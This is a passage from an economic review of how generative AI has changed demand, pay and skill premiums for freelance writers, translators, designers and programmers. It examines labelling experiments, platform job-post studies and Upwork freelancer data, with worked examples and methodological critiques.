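In the quality model, a narrower gap in quality means a smaller premium. Suppose a strong writer earns a grade of 6, a weak one earns a 4, and a client values each point at $50. The strong writer can charge $100 more. If AI lifts the weak writer to 5.5 and leaves the strong one at 6, that premium falls to $25. The strong writer also works faster and can take on more jobs, which makes up for some of the loss if there are enough clients.

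That reasoning works best for one-off jobs in which the client sees everything that matters in the finished piece. A regular client also pays a translator for knowing the company's terminology, meeting deadlines and answering for mistakes. None of this affects a grade in an online experiment, so the trials probably overstate how much of the high tier's premium would disappear. Noy and Zhang say their tasks didn't require knowledge of a particular company or precise facts. In their follow-up survey, about a third of the people who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked such knowledge.

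There is also reason to expect the opposite error. Noy and Zhang paid experienced graders to read carefully, yet different graders' grades for the same text correlated at only 0.44. A busy client with less expertise may notice even less difference between good and passable work, and so pay less extra for good work.

### What a label does to liking

Researchers usually test the premium for human work by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they say about who made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews such experiments and reports that an AI label lowered people's ratings of paintings and music, and the credibility of news headlines. In one case the label lowered ratings even though participants said they couldn't tell the human and AI works apart. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to a maker.

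*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments, 16 of them with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants rated a poem or story by ChatGPT, and some believed that a person had written it. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average, so a story that would have scored 5 scored about 4.7. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including giving the AI human qualities and describing the work as a collaboration. Their earlier paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, from March 2023, found no meaningful effect for short stories, although the label did lower ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. ChatGPT was a novelty then and wrote less well, and either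 could explain the result for stories.

When people compare real human and AI work without labels, they often prefer the AI work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, cite studies in which people who saw no labels tended to prefer AI images. They also cite an experiment in which readers gave higher ratings to poems that AI had written, but lower ratings to poems that they believed AI had written. Human artists may therefore need a label saying that a person made the work to win a preference that their pictures or poems no longer win on their own.

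### Whether people pay for it

In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they did not have to pay anything. Abel and Johnson asked 654 Americans to actually give something up. All of them read the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that it came from ChatGPT.

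The story stopped midway, and readers stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending and how many minutes of dull typing they would do for it. A random draw would set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much would get the ending for that price, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the ending was worth to them.

Readers of the AI-labelled version rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but bids averaged about 18 cents in both groups and differed by 0.2 cents. The two groups also offered to do almost the same amount of typing. Among the 36.6 percent who said they would pay more for human writing, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but did not significantly change bids.

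This is good evidence against a large premium but weaker evidence against a small one. In the same data, bids were 4.8 cents higher for each standard deviation increase in rating, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations would predict bids only about 1.3 cents lower. An experiment of this size could easily miss that difference. The readers were also halfway through a story and wanted to know how it ended. Someone choosing a novel in a shop, or an art director choosing an illustrator, decides before getting involved in the work and may want others to see the choice. Sales of labelled AI images on stock sites come closer to that situation.

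### Whether buyers believe the label

Even a real premium for human work helps human sellers only if buyers believe that a person made it. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for a generated illustration and $140 for the same picture if they were certain a person drew it. If one in four "human-made" labels is false and the buyer can't tell which, the label is worth at most $30 instead of $40. If half are false, it is worth at most $20. Honest illustrators then earn a smaller premium, and sellers who lie earn it too. Clients have more reason to believe a named illustrator with a long public record than an anonymous seller on a stock site.

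The buyer in these markets is also often not the viewer or listener. Viewers of an advertisement rarely learn who composed its music, so the advertiser gains little from paying a person to write it unless someone asks. A magazine has more reason to care, because its readers can see the illustrator's credit. Without a label, people guess, and *Beauty Is Human* finds that when they love an AI-generated picture, they tend to think a human made it. A seller who doesn't say who made the work may therefore benefit from the human premium without lying.

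## Freelance platforms: which kinds of work lost demand

The experiments measured the quality of finished work, but data from freelance platforms show whether clients still ask for that work. A client posts a job with a description, a list of required skills and usually a budget, and freelancers bid for it. Researchers can count new posts every week, so they can detect a change in demand within months. Not every post leads to a hire, however. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) reports that as few as 25 percent did on one large platform. Most of the figures below count posts, so they show how many jobs clients offered but not what freelancers earned.

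### How far job posts fell

Demirci and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on an unnamed global platform. They compared "automation-prone" jobs (writing, engineering, and software, app and web development) with "manual-intensive" ones (data entry, video services and audio services). In the eight months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, automation-prone posts fell by 21 percent relative to manual-intensive ones. The relative fall was 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software, app and web development, and 10 percent for engineering. Using two other versions of the method, they estimated the overall fall at about 16 percent.

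These estimates depend heavily on the comparison group, because data entry lost far more posts than audio or video did. The paper's before-and-after averages are detailed enough to redo the sum with a different group:

| Compared with | Writing | Software, app and web development |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry only | −22% | −11% |
| All three, as in the paper | −30% | −21% |
| Audio and video only | −34% | −25% |

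The bottom row is closest to the truth if AI also reduced demand for data entry, which is repetitive computer work. The top row is closest if demand for data entry fell for some other reason that also affected programming.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, used a finer classification. They took more than 3 million posts from a US-based platform, collected between January 2021 and September 2023, and sorted them into 116 groups of similar skills. With help from GPT-4o, they gave each group one of three labels:

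- *Substitutable* (12 groups): a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert. Most of these groups are writing and translation.
- *Complementary* (59 groups): a non-expert couldn't, but an expert could do the work in half the time or less. Much of this is programming.
- *Unaffected* (45 groups): a language model wouldn't save an expert that much time.

Posts for substitutable work fell by 24 percent relative to unaffected work, while posts for complementary work did not change significantly overall. More than half of that gap arose because posts for unaffected work rose by 17 percent. Teutloff and colleagues put the actual fall in substitutable posts at 7 percent by subtracting 17 from 24, but their regression coefficients imply a fall of about 11 percent.

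*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divided 1.6 million jobs into 1,083 small markets and split these by AI exposure. Posts in the more exposed markets fell by 22 percent relative to the others, or about 20 percent on the scale the other two studies use.

| Study | Period | Comparison group | Relative change in posts | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2021 to July 2023 | Data entry, video and audio services | −21% | Only three comparison categories, which moved differently |
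| Teutloff and colleagues | January 2021 to September 2023 | 45 groups of skills labelled unaffected | −24% for substitutable work | Labels rest on judgements about what ChatGPT could do |
| Liu and colleagues | September 2021 to August 2023 | Markets with lower AI exposure | −20% | Exposure scores stand in for actual use of AI |

The three results are close, but they may not be fully independent. Demirci and colleagues found 2,712 different skill tags in their data and Liu and colleagues found 2,719, over almost the same months, so both may have studied the same platform. Still, a relative fall of about a fifth within nine months looks well supported for writing and fairly well supported for programming.

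### Differences within an occupation

Changes in demand varied widely within broad categories of work. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, posts for writing "About us" pages fell by 59 percent and property descriptions by 52 percent, while blog writing fell by 20 percent. Fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos showed no significant fall. Translation between Western European languages fell by 23 percent. Less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew did better, consistent with language models being weaker in them. Posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. Estimates for single groups are noisy, and Teutloff and colleagues advise readers to trust only the extremes.

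In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Stephany (2026) explains such differences by how narrow the task is. A client can describe a press release or a basic logo in a sentence and easily compare offers, and AI also does these jobs well. A legal translator sells knowledge of the law and of the consequences of a wrong phrase, along with the translation. The contrast between "About us" pages and editing fits this account. As with Autor and Thompson's theory, though, a fair test must classify the jobs beforehand.

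The evidence on image work is less consistent. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 percent relative to manual-intensive work in the year after image generators reached the public in July 2022. The fall was already about 13 percent before ChatGPT came out. Their four methods give falls of 12 to 18 percent for graphic design, but for 3D modelling one method gives a fall of only 3 percent, which could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect in two separate analyses of image work. If the two teams used the same platform, the difference must come from how they grouped and compared the jobs.

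### Small jobs and large projects

Clients state how long they expect a job to take, so Teutloff and colleagues can look for a shift up-market. The first column of figures below shows the change in substitutable work relative to unaffected work, and the second shows the actual change that their coefficients imply.

| Expected length | Relative to unaffected work | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% | −16% |
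| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% | 0% |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% | +7% |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% | 0% |

Only the relative fall in the shortest jobs is statistically significant. About half of all substitutable posts were this short, so they account for most of the loss. The number of longer projects hardly grew. Their share of posts rose because there were fewer short gigs, although Teutloff and colleagues describe the change as a shift of work from short gigs to longer projects.

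The evidence that the remaining work pays better is weaker. According to the published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?*, the remaining automation-prone jobs are more complex and offer higher pay. In the 2024 working paper, clients' maximum budgets for these jobs rose by 5.7 percent relative to manual-intensive work, and complexity rose by 0.5 percent. A maximum budget isn't what the freelancer receives. Complexity is measured by the number of skill tags on a post, so the increase for a job with five tags is about a fortieth of a tag.

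Both figures compare each employer's posts before and after ChatGPT's release, so they cover only employers who posted in both periods. The average budget therefore can't rise just because clients with small budgets left the platform, but it can still rise if the remaining employers stopped posting small jobs. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in budgets, and their central estimate for substitutable work was a fall of 12 percent.

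Total spending is a better test of an up-market shift, since it should then fall by less than the number of jobs. The main regression in Liu and colleagues implies that the value of completed contracts fell by about 27 percent in the exposed markets, compared with 20 percent for the number of posts (their text puts the fall in contract value at 34.6 percent). The contract estimate is imprecise and compatible with a fall of anywhere from 13 to 39 percent. Still, it gives no sign that larger projects made up for the lost small ones on that platform. Stephany notes, however, that Upwork reports growth in contracts worth over $1,000.

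### Requests for beginners and for experienced freelancers

Clients on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied can also say what level of experience they want. The lowest option is to hire an inexperienced freelancer cheaply. In complementary work, posts for novices fell by 15 percent relative to unaffected work, with no significant change for the other two levels. The paper's abstract summarizes this as a decline in demand for novice workers. The actual changes that the coefficients imply look rather different:

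| Level requested | Unaffected work | Complementary work | Substitutable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +34% | +14% | +11% |
| Intermediate | +14% | +11% | −14% |
| Veteran | +19% | +14% | −12% |

Posts for novices rose in all three kinds of work, though in complementary work they rose much less than they might have otherwise, if unaffected work is a fair guide. In writing and translation, posts for experienced freelancers fell while posts for cheap beginners rose slightly. This only hints that clients were switching to cheaper freelancers, because the relative falls in substitutable work don't differ significantly across the three experience levels. Still, it counts against the simple view that AI replaces beginners but not experts.

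Only about a tenth of posts asked for novices, and a client who wants an experienced person may still hire a beginner. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI helped junior employees do work that their employers used to give to novice freelancers. They can't test this because their data doesn't cover the clients' own staff. In a later review that shares two authors with the study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the evidence on novices from platforms and similar sources "mild" and find a larger decline in studies based on surveys, payment records and administrative data.

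### More bidders and a move into programming

Job posts fell faster than the number of freelancers competing for them. In the exposed markets that Liu and colleagues studied, posts fell by 20 percent and total bids by about 15 percent, while the average number of bids per job rose by about 15 percent. The exact size of that rise is uncertain, because the two totals alone would imply only 5 or 6 percent. Teutloff and colleagues found 22 percent more applicants per substitutable job, and could explain almost all of this increase by the fall in posts, as roughly the same number of people were competing for fewer jobs.

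The increase was largest in programming. Posts for exposed programming work fell about as much as posts for other exposed work, but bids fell much less. Liu and colleagues considered whether ChatGPT might have brought new programmers to the platform or existing freelancers might have moved into programming from other fields. To distinguish between these explanations, they counted the people who registered and placed a first bid each month. The change in this number did not differ significantly between programming and other exposed work, so newcomers don't explain the extra bids. ChatGPT could still have affected entry by raising or lowering it equally in both.

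Liu and colleagues then followed 132,260 freelancers who bid both before and after ChatGPT's release. These freelancers made up less than 7 percent of all bidders in those two years but placed 60 percent of the bids. Liu and colleagues measured a move into programming by the share of programming skills in the jobs each person bid on. Greater exposure to ChatGPT raised this share by 7.0 percentage points among freelancers with a perfect rating, compared with 1.4 points among everyone else. It raised the share by 10.8 points among those who had earned anything on the platform before ChatGPT, and lowered it slightly among those who had earned nothing.

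Liu and colleagues call the first group in each comparison high-skilled, but "established" might be a better word. Three quarters of the freelancers had no reviews, and Liu and colleagues classify them as low-skilled. An excellent translator who had just joined would be in the same group as a poor one. The comparisons are also based on what people bid on, and bidding on a programming job is much easier than winning one.

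Moving towards programming seems to have protected freelancers' income. Among freelancers who already had earnings and worked only in exposed markets, those who didn't move lost 20.8 percent of their monthly income relative to freelancers in less exposed work. Those who moved had no significant loss. But they may have been more able or more determined to begin with, so a typical writer can't count on the same result. Programming jobs paid about 40 percent more than others, but their number was falling too, and each writer who arrived added to the competition for them.

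### Does AI help workers until it gets too good?

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, reached a much more positive conclusion about web developers. They used difference-in-differences on data from May 2022 to October 2023 from a platform that serves more than 180 countries. They measured each freelancer's volume of work and monthly earnings rather than posts. After ChatGPT's release, both measures fell significantly for translators and rose significantly for web developers.

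They explain the contrast with a model in which freelancers compete by choosing how much work to take on. Better AI lets some clients do without a freelancer, and it also reduces the time a freelancer needs for each job. In an invented example, a market has two identical freelancers. The client willing to pay the most would pay the amount in the second column below, and each job the two freelancers offer lowers the price by $1.

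| AI tool | Keenest client would pay | Freelancer's cost per job | Price | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $40 | $60 | 20 | $400 |
| Weak | $95 | $25 | $48 | 23 | $544 |
| Better | $75 | $15 | $35 | 20 | $400 |
| Best | $50 | $10 | $23 | 13 | $178 |

The first tool saves freelancers $15 a job and lowers the most any client would pay by only $5, so they gain. The second saves them another $10 but lowers that maximum by $20, so they lose. Qiao, Rui and Xiong call the point where gains turn into losses the *inflection point*. Each improvement in AI helps workers before that point (the "honeymoon phase") and hurts them after it (the "substitution phase"). A freelancer's costs can't fall below zero, while clients can keep leaving until there are none, which is one reason to expect the losses to outweigh the gains eventually. On this account,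 translation had passed its inflection point by the end of 2022, but web development hadn't.

To test the idea, they added eleven more fields and treated the release of GPT-4 as a second improvement. Freelancers in some fields gained both times, some lost both times, and some gained the first time and lost the second. No field showed a loss followed by a gain, the one order the argument rules out.

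This is weaker support than it may seem. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, when many clients had barely tried the first version. If freelancers adopted the tool faster than clients did, their gains would come before their losses even if AI had stopped improving. Continued gains in a field also can't easily refute the argument, because the field may not have reached its inflection point yet.

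The other studies don't find a honeymoon for web developers, even in the same period. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for software, app and web development fell by 21 percent. Teutloff and colleagues found the largest programming losses in JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the basic languages of web pages. Fewer posts could still mean more work for each remaining developer, but that can't fully explain why the studies disagree. Qiao, Rui and Xiong report that total transactions rose in fields where freelancers gained, whereas Liu and colleagues' estimates imply that the value of exposed programming contracts fell by about a quarter relative to less exposed work. Qiao, Rui and Xiong think the two teams probably studied different platforms, so web developers may really have done better on one than on the other.

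More recent evidence is indirect. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) combines a model of which tasks AI can change with a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi. The model estimates high disruption in writing and in web and software development, and the freelancers reported growing competition. But the paper uses "disruption" to mean a change in how people work, which could include becoming more productive, and a survey of 52 people in one city can't show what happened to web developers' earnings worldwide. Confirming that web development has passed an inflection point would take earnings data that extends through 2025 and 2026, when coding tools were far stronger, and shows a rise followed by a fall.

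### Work that job posts don't capture

A company that stops posting translation jobs may have switched to AI, given the work to an employee who uses AI, or hired its favourite freelancer directly to avoid the platform's fees. All three look the same in a count of posts, but in the last case the freelancer has lost no work. Counts of posts, like counts of orders, also leave out buyers who use AI without ever posting a job, so they miss most of the market expansion.

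In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), who works at the expense-management company Ramp, used its payment records to study firms that bought from freelance platforms in both of the first two quarters of 2022. More than half of these firms spent nothing on the platforms in the second quarter of 2025. The platforms' share of the firms' total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

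These figures run two years longer than the studies of posts, but they exaggerate the decline because the sample includes only firms that were already customers in early 2022 and leaves out any that joined later. A company that hired freelancers for a new website that spring might well have spent nothing three years later even without AI. Stevens doesn't report how many customers normally stop buying over three years. AI spending also rose more than five times as much as platform spending fell, so most of the increase must have paid for something other than replacing freelancers.

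Stevens also estimates that the firms most dependent on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from platforms, compared with 30 cents for a less dependent group. Stevens reads the 3-cent figure as a large cost saving, but it could also be low because firms that had spent unusually heavily on freelancers in 2022 would tend to cut back anyway. Every dollar they cut for other reasons makes AI look like a cheaper replacement. The most dependent firms' platform spending had also already fallen between late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

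The studies of posts end in the summer of 2023, and Qiao, Rui and Xiong's data ends that October, so they all measure reactions to tools much weaker than today's. Teutloff and colleagues put most graphic design and illustration in the unaffected group because they classified skills by what ChatGPT could do at its release, when it couldn't produce images. Removing graphic design from that group hardly changed their results. The clients who had stopped posting by 2023 were the ones who found early AI work good enough, and the quality model predicts that more demanding clients will leave later.

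## Freelance platforms: whether skilled workers kept their advantage

Job posts can fall while the best writers earn as much as before, if clients drop only the weakest ones. To see who lost work, researchers have to follow individual freelancers, which they can do on Upwork because public profiles list each person's past contracts.

### Jobs and earnings in the first months

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and its monthly earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the others. For freelancers in design, image editing and art, jobs fell by 2.1 percent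 and earnings by 5.2 percent after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

These falls aren't ordinary percentages, so they can't be compared directly with the seemingly much larger drop of about a fifth in job posts. Most freelancers started no job in a typical month, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Hui and colleagues therefore transformed jobs and earnings with the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also accepts zeros. A change of 0.02 on this scale is about 2 percent for someone with dozens of jobs, but it can't be read as 2 percent for a group that averages one job every two or three months.

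Their appendix also reports a Poisson regression, which directly estimates the percentage change in the average number of jobs. It implies a fall of about 14 percent for writing, with a plausible range from 4 to 24 percent, which is much closer to the estimates from studies of job posts. The estimate for image work is too imprecise to be useful.

The earnings figure is less certain. It falls to 3.5 percent, which could be due to chance, when Hui and colleagues leave out their control variables, and rises to 9.5 percent when they compare the same freelancers with the year before. It would also have changed if they had recorded earnings in cents instead of dollars, because the step from no income to some income would have been larger on the transformed scale.

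### Six measures of quality

Hui and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of freelancers' work, so they used six indirect ones. If quality protected freelancers, those who scored higher on these measures should have lost less.

An earlier version of the paper, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), compares freelancers above and below the median on each measure, or with and without Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. The first two columns of results below give the extra change for the stronger group in writing, in hundredths of a unit on the transformed scale. The last two columns summarize the final version, which uses exact values instead of splitting freelancers at the median, and list only differences statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

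| Measure of quality | Jobs, writing (2023) | Earnings, writing (2023) | Writing (2024) | Image work (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past jobs | −0.7 | −3.6 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Past income on Upwork | −1.2 | −2.9 | Larger loss of jobs | Larger loss of jobs and earnings |
| Experience level that clients requested in past jobs | −1.9 (significant) | −1.5 | Larger loss of jobs | Larger loss of jobs and earnings |
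| Top Rated badge | −2.4 (significant) | −8.7 (significant) | Larger loss of jobs and earnings | No clear difference |
| Hourly rate | −1.1 | −5.1 | Larger loss of jobs and earnings | No clear difference |
| Success rate | −0.2 | −2.8 | Larger loss of jobs and earnings | Larger loss of jobs and earnings |

The final version compares jobs and earnings separately, which gives 24 such comparisons. Stronger freelancers lost significantly more in 14 of them and significantly less in none.

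It is much less clear whether badge holders lost a larger *share* of their work, because they usually had more to lose. Among writers, jobs fell by 0.041 on the transformed scale for badge holders and by 0.017 for others, a ratio of about 2.4. If badge holders started with roughly 2.4 times as many jobs, both groups lost about the same proportion, but if they started with five times as many, they lost a smaller proportion. Hui and colleagues don't report how many jobs each group had.

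The success rate has a similar problem. It averages 62 percent, but the figures are so spread out that nearly everyone must be close to 0 or 100. Freelancers at 0 probably have too few jobs to get a score, so the comparison is largely between active freelancers and barely active ones. That would explain why the success rate made almost no difference to jobs when the 2023 version compared the upper and lower halves.

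The best-known claim from this research is wrong by a factor of 100. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, quotes Hui as saying that every 1 percent of extra past earnings brought a further fall of 0.5 percent in jobs and 1.7 percent in monthly income. The same claim appears in the paper's text, but the paper's table also puts past income on the transformed scale, where one unit means about 2.7 times as much income. A writer who had earned $2,700 on the platform lost about 0.5 percent more jobs and 1.7 percent more income than one who had earned $1,000, and the income figure isn't significant at the 5 percent level. If the press release were right, a writer with past earnings 10 percent above a colleague's would have lost an extra 17 percent of income, more than three times the average loss.

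Hui and colleagues suggest three reasons why strong freelancers might lose more than weaker ones. They may do jobs that AI replaces more easily, weaker freelancers may gain more from using AI, or strong freelancers may have kept their prices high when a cheap substitute arrived. The third reason fits their finding that stronger freelancers charged more per job and didn't cut their prices significantly. In their Brookings article, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they favour the second, which matches the trials in which AI narrowed skill gaps, but they can't test this because their data don't show who used AI.

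### How much clients rely on skill and price

Siddiq and Zhang cover a much longer period. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers in all categories of work through 2.26 million contracts, from January 2021 to March 2026. Their method has five steps:

1. They divide each profile into four parts: self-presentation (title, description and skill tags), credentials (education, employment and portfolio), reputation (past contracts, ratings, feedback and badges) and the posted hourly rate. They call the first three "human capital signals".
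2. They use a small language model to turn the text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. For each quarter, they fit a formula that predicts from these four parts how many contracts each person won. They predict each freelancer's contracts with a formula fitted to other freelancers, so it can't simply memorize the answers. It explains about a third of the variation.
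4. They split each prediction into the amounts that the four parts contribute, using a method called *Shapley values*.
5. They check whether these amounts changed more after ChatGPT's release in categories with higher AI exposure.

An invented case with two parts, price and skill signals, shows how the fourth step works. Suppose the average freelancer wins 2 contracts a quarter. For one translator, the formula predicts 2.2 contracts from price alone, 3.0 from skill signals alone and 3.4 from both. Price adds 0.2 by itself and 0.4 when skill is already included, so its contribution is the average of the two, 0.3. Skill adds 1.0 by itself and 1.2 when price is already included, so its contribution is 1.1. The contributions sum to 1.4, the difference between the translator's 3.4 and the average of 2.

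The table gives the changes for the most exposed category, translation, relative to a category with no exposure.

| Outcome | Whole period after ChatGPT | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the three skill signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Demand gap between strong and weak profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
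| Demand gap between expensive and cheap freelancers | −3.2% (could be chance) | −7.9% |

The 7.8 percent fall measures how much less work the formula predicts for people in exposed categories because of what their profiles contain. It doesn't necessarily show that clients care less about skill, because a profile also shows what someone does for a living. If clients needed fewer translators, the formula would associate "Hindi translation" in a title with fewer contracts. The contribution of the skill signals would then fall even if clients chose translators as carefully as ever.

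The contributions of skill and price together fell by about 7 percent, almost exactly as much as contracts did. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that this total decline follows mechanically from the fall in demand. An hourly rate reveals little about a person's occupation, so most of the decline had to appear in the skill signals.

They put more weight on the rise in price's contribution despite the general decline. But the rise is small, and their main model uses a single formula for the whole platform in each quarter. If high rates became less of an advantage across the platform, and translators and writers charge less than the average freelancer, price's contribution would rise for them without any change specific to exposed work.

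### The gap between strong and weak profiles

The last two rows of the table test commoditization more directly. Siddiq and Zhang call a profile strong if, before ChatGPT, its skill signals added more than the median amount to predicted demand. Freelancers with strong profiles still won more contracts afterwards, but their lead shrank more in exposed categories. Work also moved towards cheaper freelancers, at least in the last four quarters, which counts against the idea that clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality.

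Strong freelancers' lead would have narrowed even if a general drop in demand for translators had reduced everyone's contracts by the same proportion. Siddiq and Zhang measure demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, since the median freelancer had none in a typical quarter. If a strong freelancer goes from eight contracts to four and a weak one from two to one, both lose half their work, but on this scale the strong one falls by 0.59 and the weak one by 0.41, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.18. A freelancer who starts with no contracts can't fall at all, which also narrows the gap.

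The result is also less certain than a dataset of nearly 50,000 freelancers suggests, because everyone in a category has the same exposure score and there are only 102 categories. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the scores among the categories 2,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. The gap between strong and weak profiles changed at least as much as it did with the real scores in 35 percent of shuffles for the whole period and 17 percent for the last four quarters. For the gap between expensive and cheap freelancers, the figures were 41 and 12 percent. But only 4.4 percent of shuffles produced both a narrower skill gap and a shift to cheaper freelancers as large as the real ones, and 0.5 percent did so for the last four quarters. The two changes together are therefore better evidence than either one alone, especially towards the end of the period.

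The study's exposure scores also limit what it can show about particular markets. The scores measure what language models can do, so they treat graphic design (0), illustration (0.05) and most software development (0.053) as unexposed or nearly so. If clients became less choosy about designers too, the study would underestimate commoditization. Legal and general translation both score 0.8, so the results don't show whether higher-stakes work held up better.

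### When applications stop revealing skill

Clients could also rely less on skill signals because AI has made those signals less informative. A client might then still be willing to pay for a better writer but be unable to tell which applicant writes better.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran an experiment in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches to employers and investors, with or without ChatGPT. The researchers compared evaluators' guesses about each writer's experience with the writer's actual experience. ChatGPT made the pitches better but more alike, and evaluators' errors rose by 4 to 9 percent. Evaluators also wanted 6 to 9 percent more information from other, costlier sources, such as background checks.

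The effect depends on whom AI helps more. Suppose an expert's unaided pitch deserves 8 points and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 4 for the novice, the scores become 9 and 8, and a hurried reader may not notice the difference. If it adds 4 for the expert and 1 for the novice, the scores become 12 and 5, and the expert is easier to spot. Cowgill and colleagues found the second pattern among people from countries where English isn't the main language, possibly because AI removed the language errors that had hidden some experts' knowledge. AI could therefore help a skilled translator or programmer in such a country reach better-paying clients.

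These experiments weren't on a freelance platform, but two studies of cover letters suggest the same pattern. According to Siddiq and Zhang, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that an AI writing tool led freelancers to tailor their letters more closely to each job, while tailoring became a weaker predictor of a reply. They describe a similar result from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), where a customized letter lost some of its advantage once customizing took little effort.

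If Siddiq and Zhang's other results are right, the ease of writing with AI can't be the whole explanation, because credentials and reputation lost about as much as self-presentation. A chatbot can polish a description but can't easily give someone a degree or a list of satisfied clients. However, all three parts of the profile reveal a person's occupation, so a general drop in demand for translators could produce similar declines in all three.

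Reputation may have been losing value even without AI. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites earlier research showing that reputation scores on online marketplaces often bunch at the top, so they distinguish quality less well over time. The average score in Hui and colleagues' data was already 4.8 out of 5. Comparing exposed with unexposed categories removes this problem only if scores became equally uninformative in both.

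### Luck, missing accounts and direct clients

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose two writers each average 4 contracts a quarter, but in late 2022 one happens to win 7 and the other 1. A researcher who sorts them by that quarter would call the first a top freelancer. When both return to 4, the top freelancer's advantage disappears for reasons unrelated to AI.

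Siddiq and Zhang partly avoid this problem by sorting freelancers on the demand their profiles predict, averaged over the seven quarters before ChatGPT, instead of on the contracts they won. But the profiles' reputation measure includes past jobs, and predicted demand has a correlation of 0.71 with actual demand in those quarters. Comparison with the unexposed categories corrects for the remaining bias if luck matters equally in exposed and unexposed work. A stable gap before ChatGPT wouldn't rule out the problem, because the sorting uses those same quarters. A better check would be to sort freelancers using only 2021 data and see whether the gap had already narrowed by autumn 2022.

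Hui and colleagues' results may be more vulnerable to regression to the mean. They measure past income up to the release of ChatGPT, and the paper doesn't say whether the analysis accounts for any decline in earnings among strong freelancers in unaffected occupations. If it doesn't, the estimated effect of AI could include declines that would have happened anyway.

Both studies also miss anyone who closed their account before the researchers collected the profiles, in April 2023 for Hui and colleagues and March 2026 for Siddiq and Zhang. If weak writers who lost all their work were the most likely to delete their accounts, the weak writers still in the data would be the more successful ones, and the gap would seem to narrow more than it did. If strong writers were more likely to leave because of lost work, the bias would go the other way.

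Another problem is that Siddiq and Zhang describe freelancers in 2021 using their 2026 profiles, except for reputation. A copywriter who lost work and became a marketing strategist would appear to have been a strategist all along, in a less exposed category. Siddiq and Zhang argue that such moves would make their estimates too small. Their price ranking seems fairly reliable, since the rates they could observe from before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.85 with the rates posted in 2026. However, they could observe the earlier rates only for hourly contracts, which make up 39 percent of the total.

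Finally, a good freelancer may start working directly for a regular client. If the profile stays online, both studies count this person as unhired. This happened before AI too, so it would distort the results only if it became more common in exposed work. It might have, because Liu and colleagues found that competition for each exposed job increased, which gives freelancers with loyal clients more reason to leave the platform. Hui and colleagues cite 2017 research suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes. That makes a large effect less likely, but the research predates the AI tools.

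### How skilled freelancers changed their bids

*Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024) compares Upwork freelancers' behaviour after ChatGPT's release with their behaviour a year earlier. Freelancers concentrated their bids on fewer kinds of work, and their bids became less similar to their own earlier ones and to those of other freelancers. More skilled and experienced freelancers changed less, and tended to stay in their field and add AI to what they offered there. The study measured skill by the level clients had requested in the jobs a freelancer had completed.

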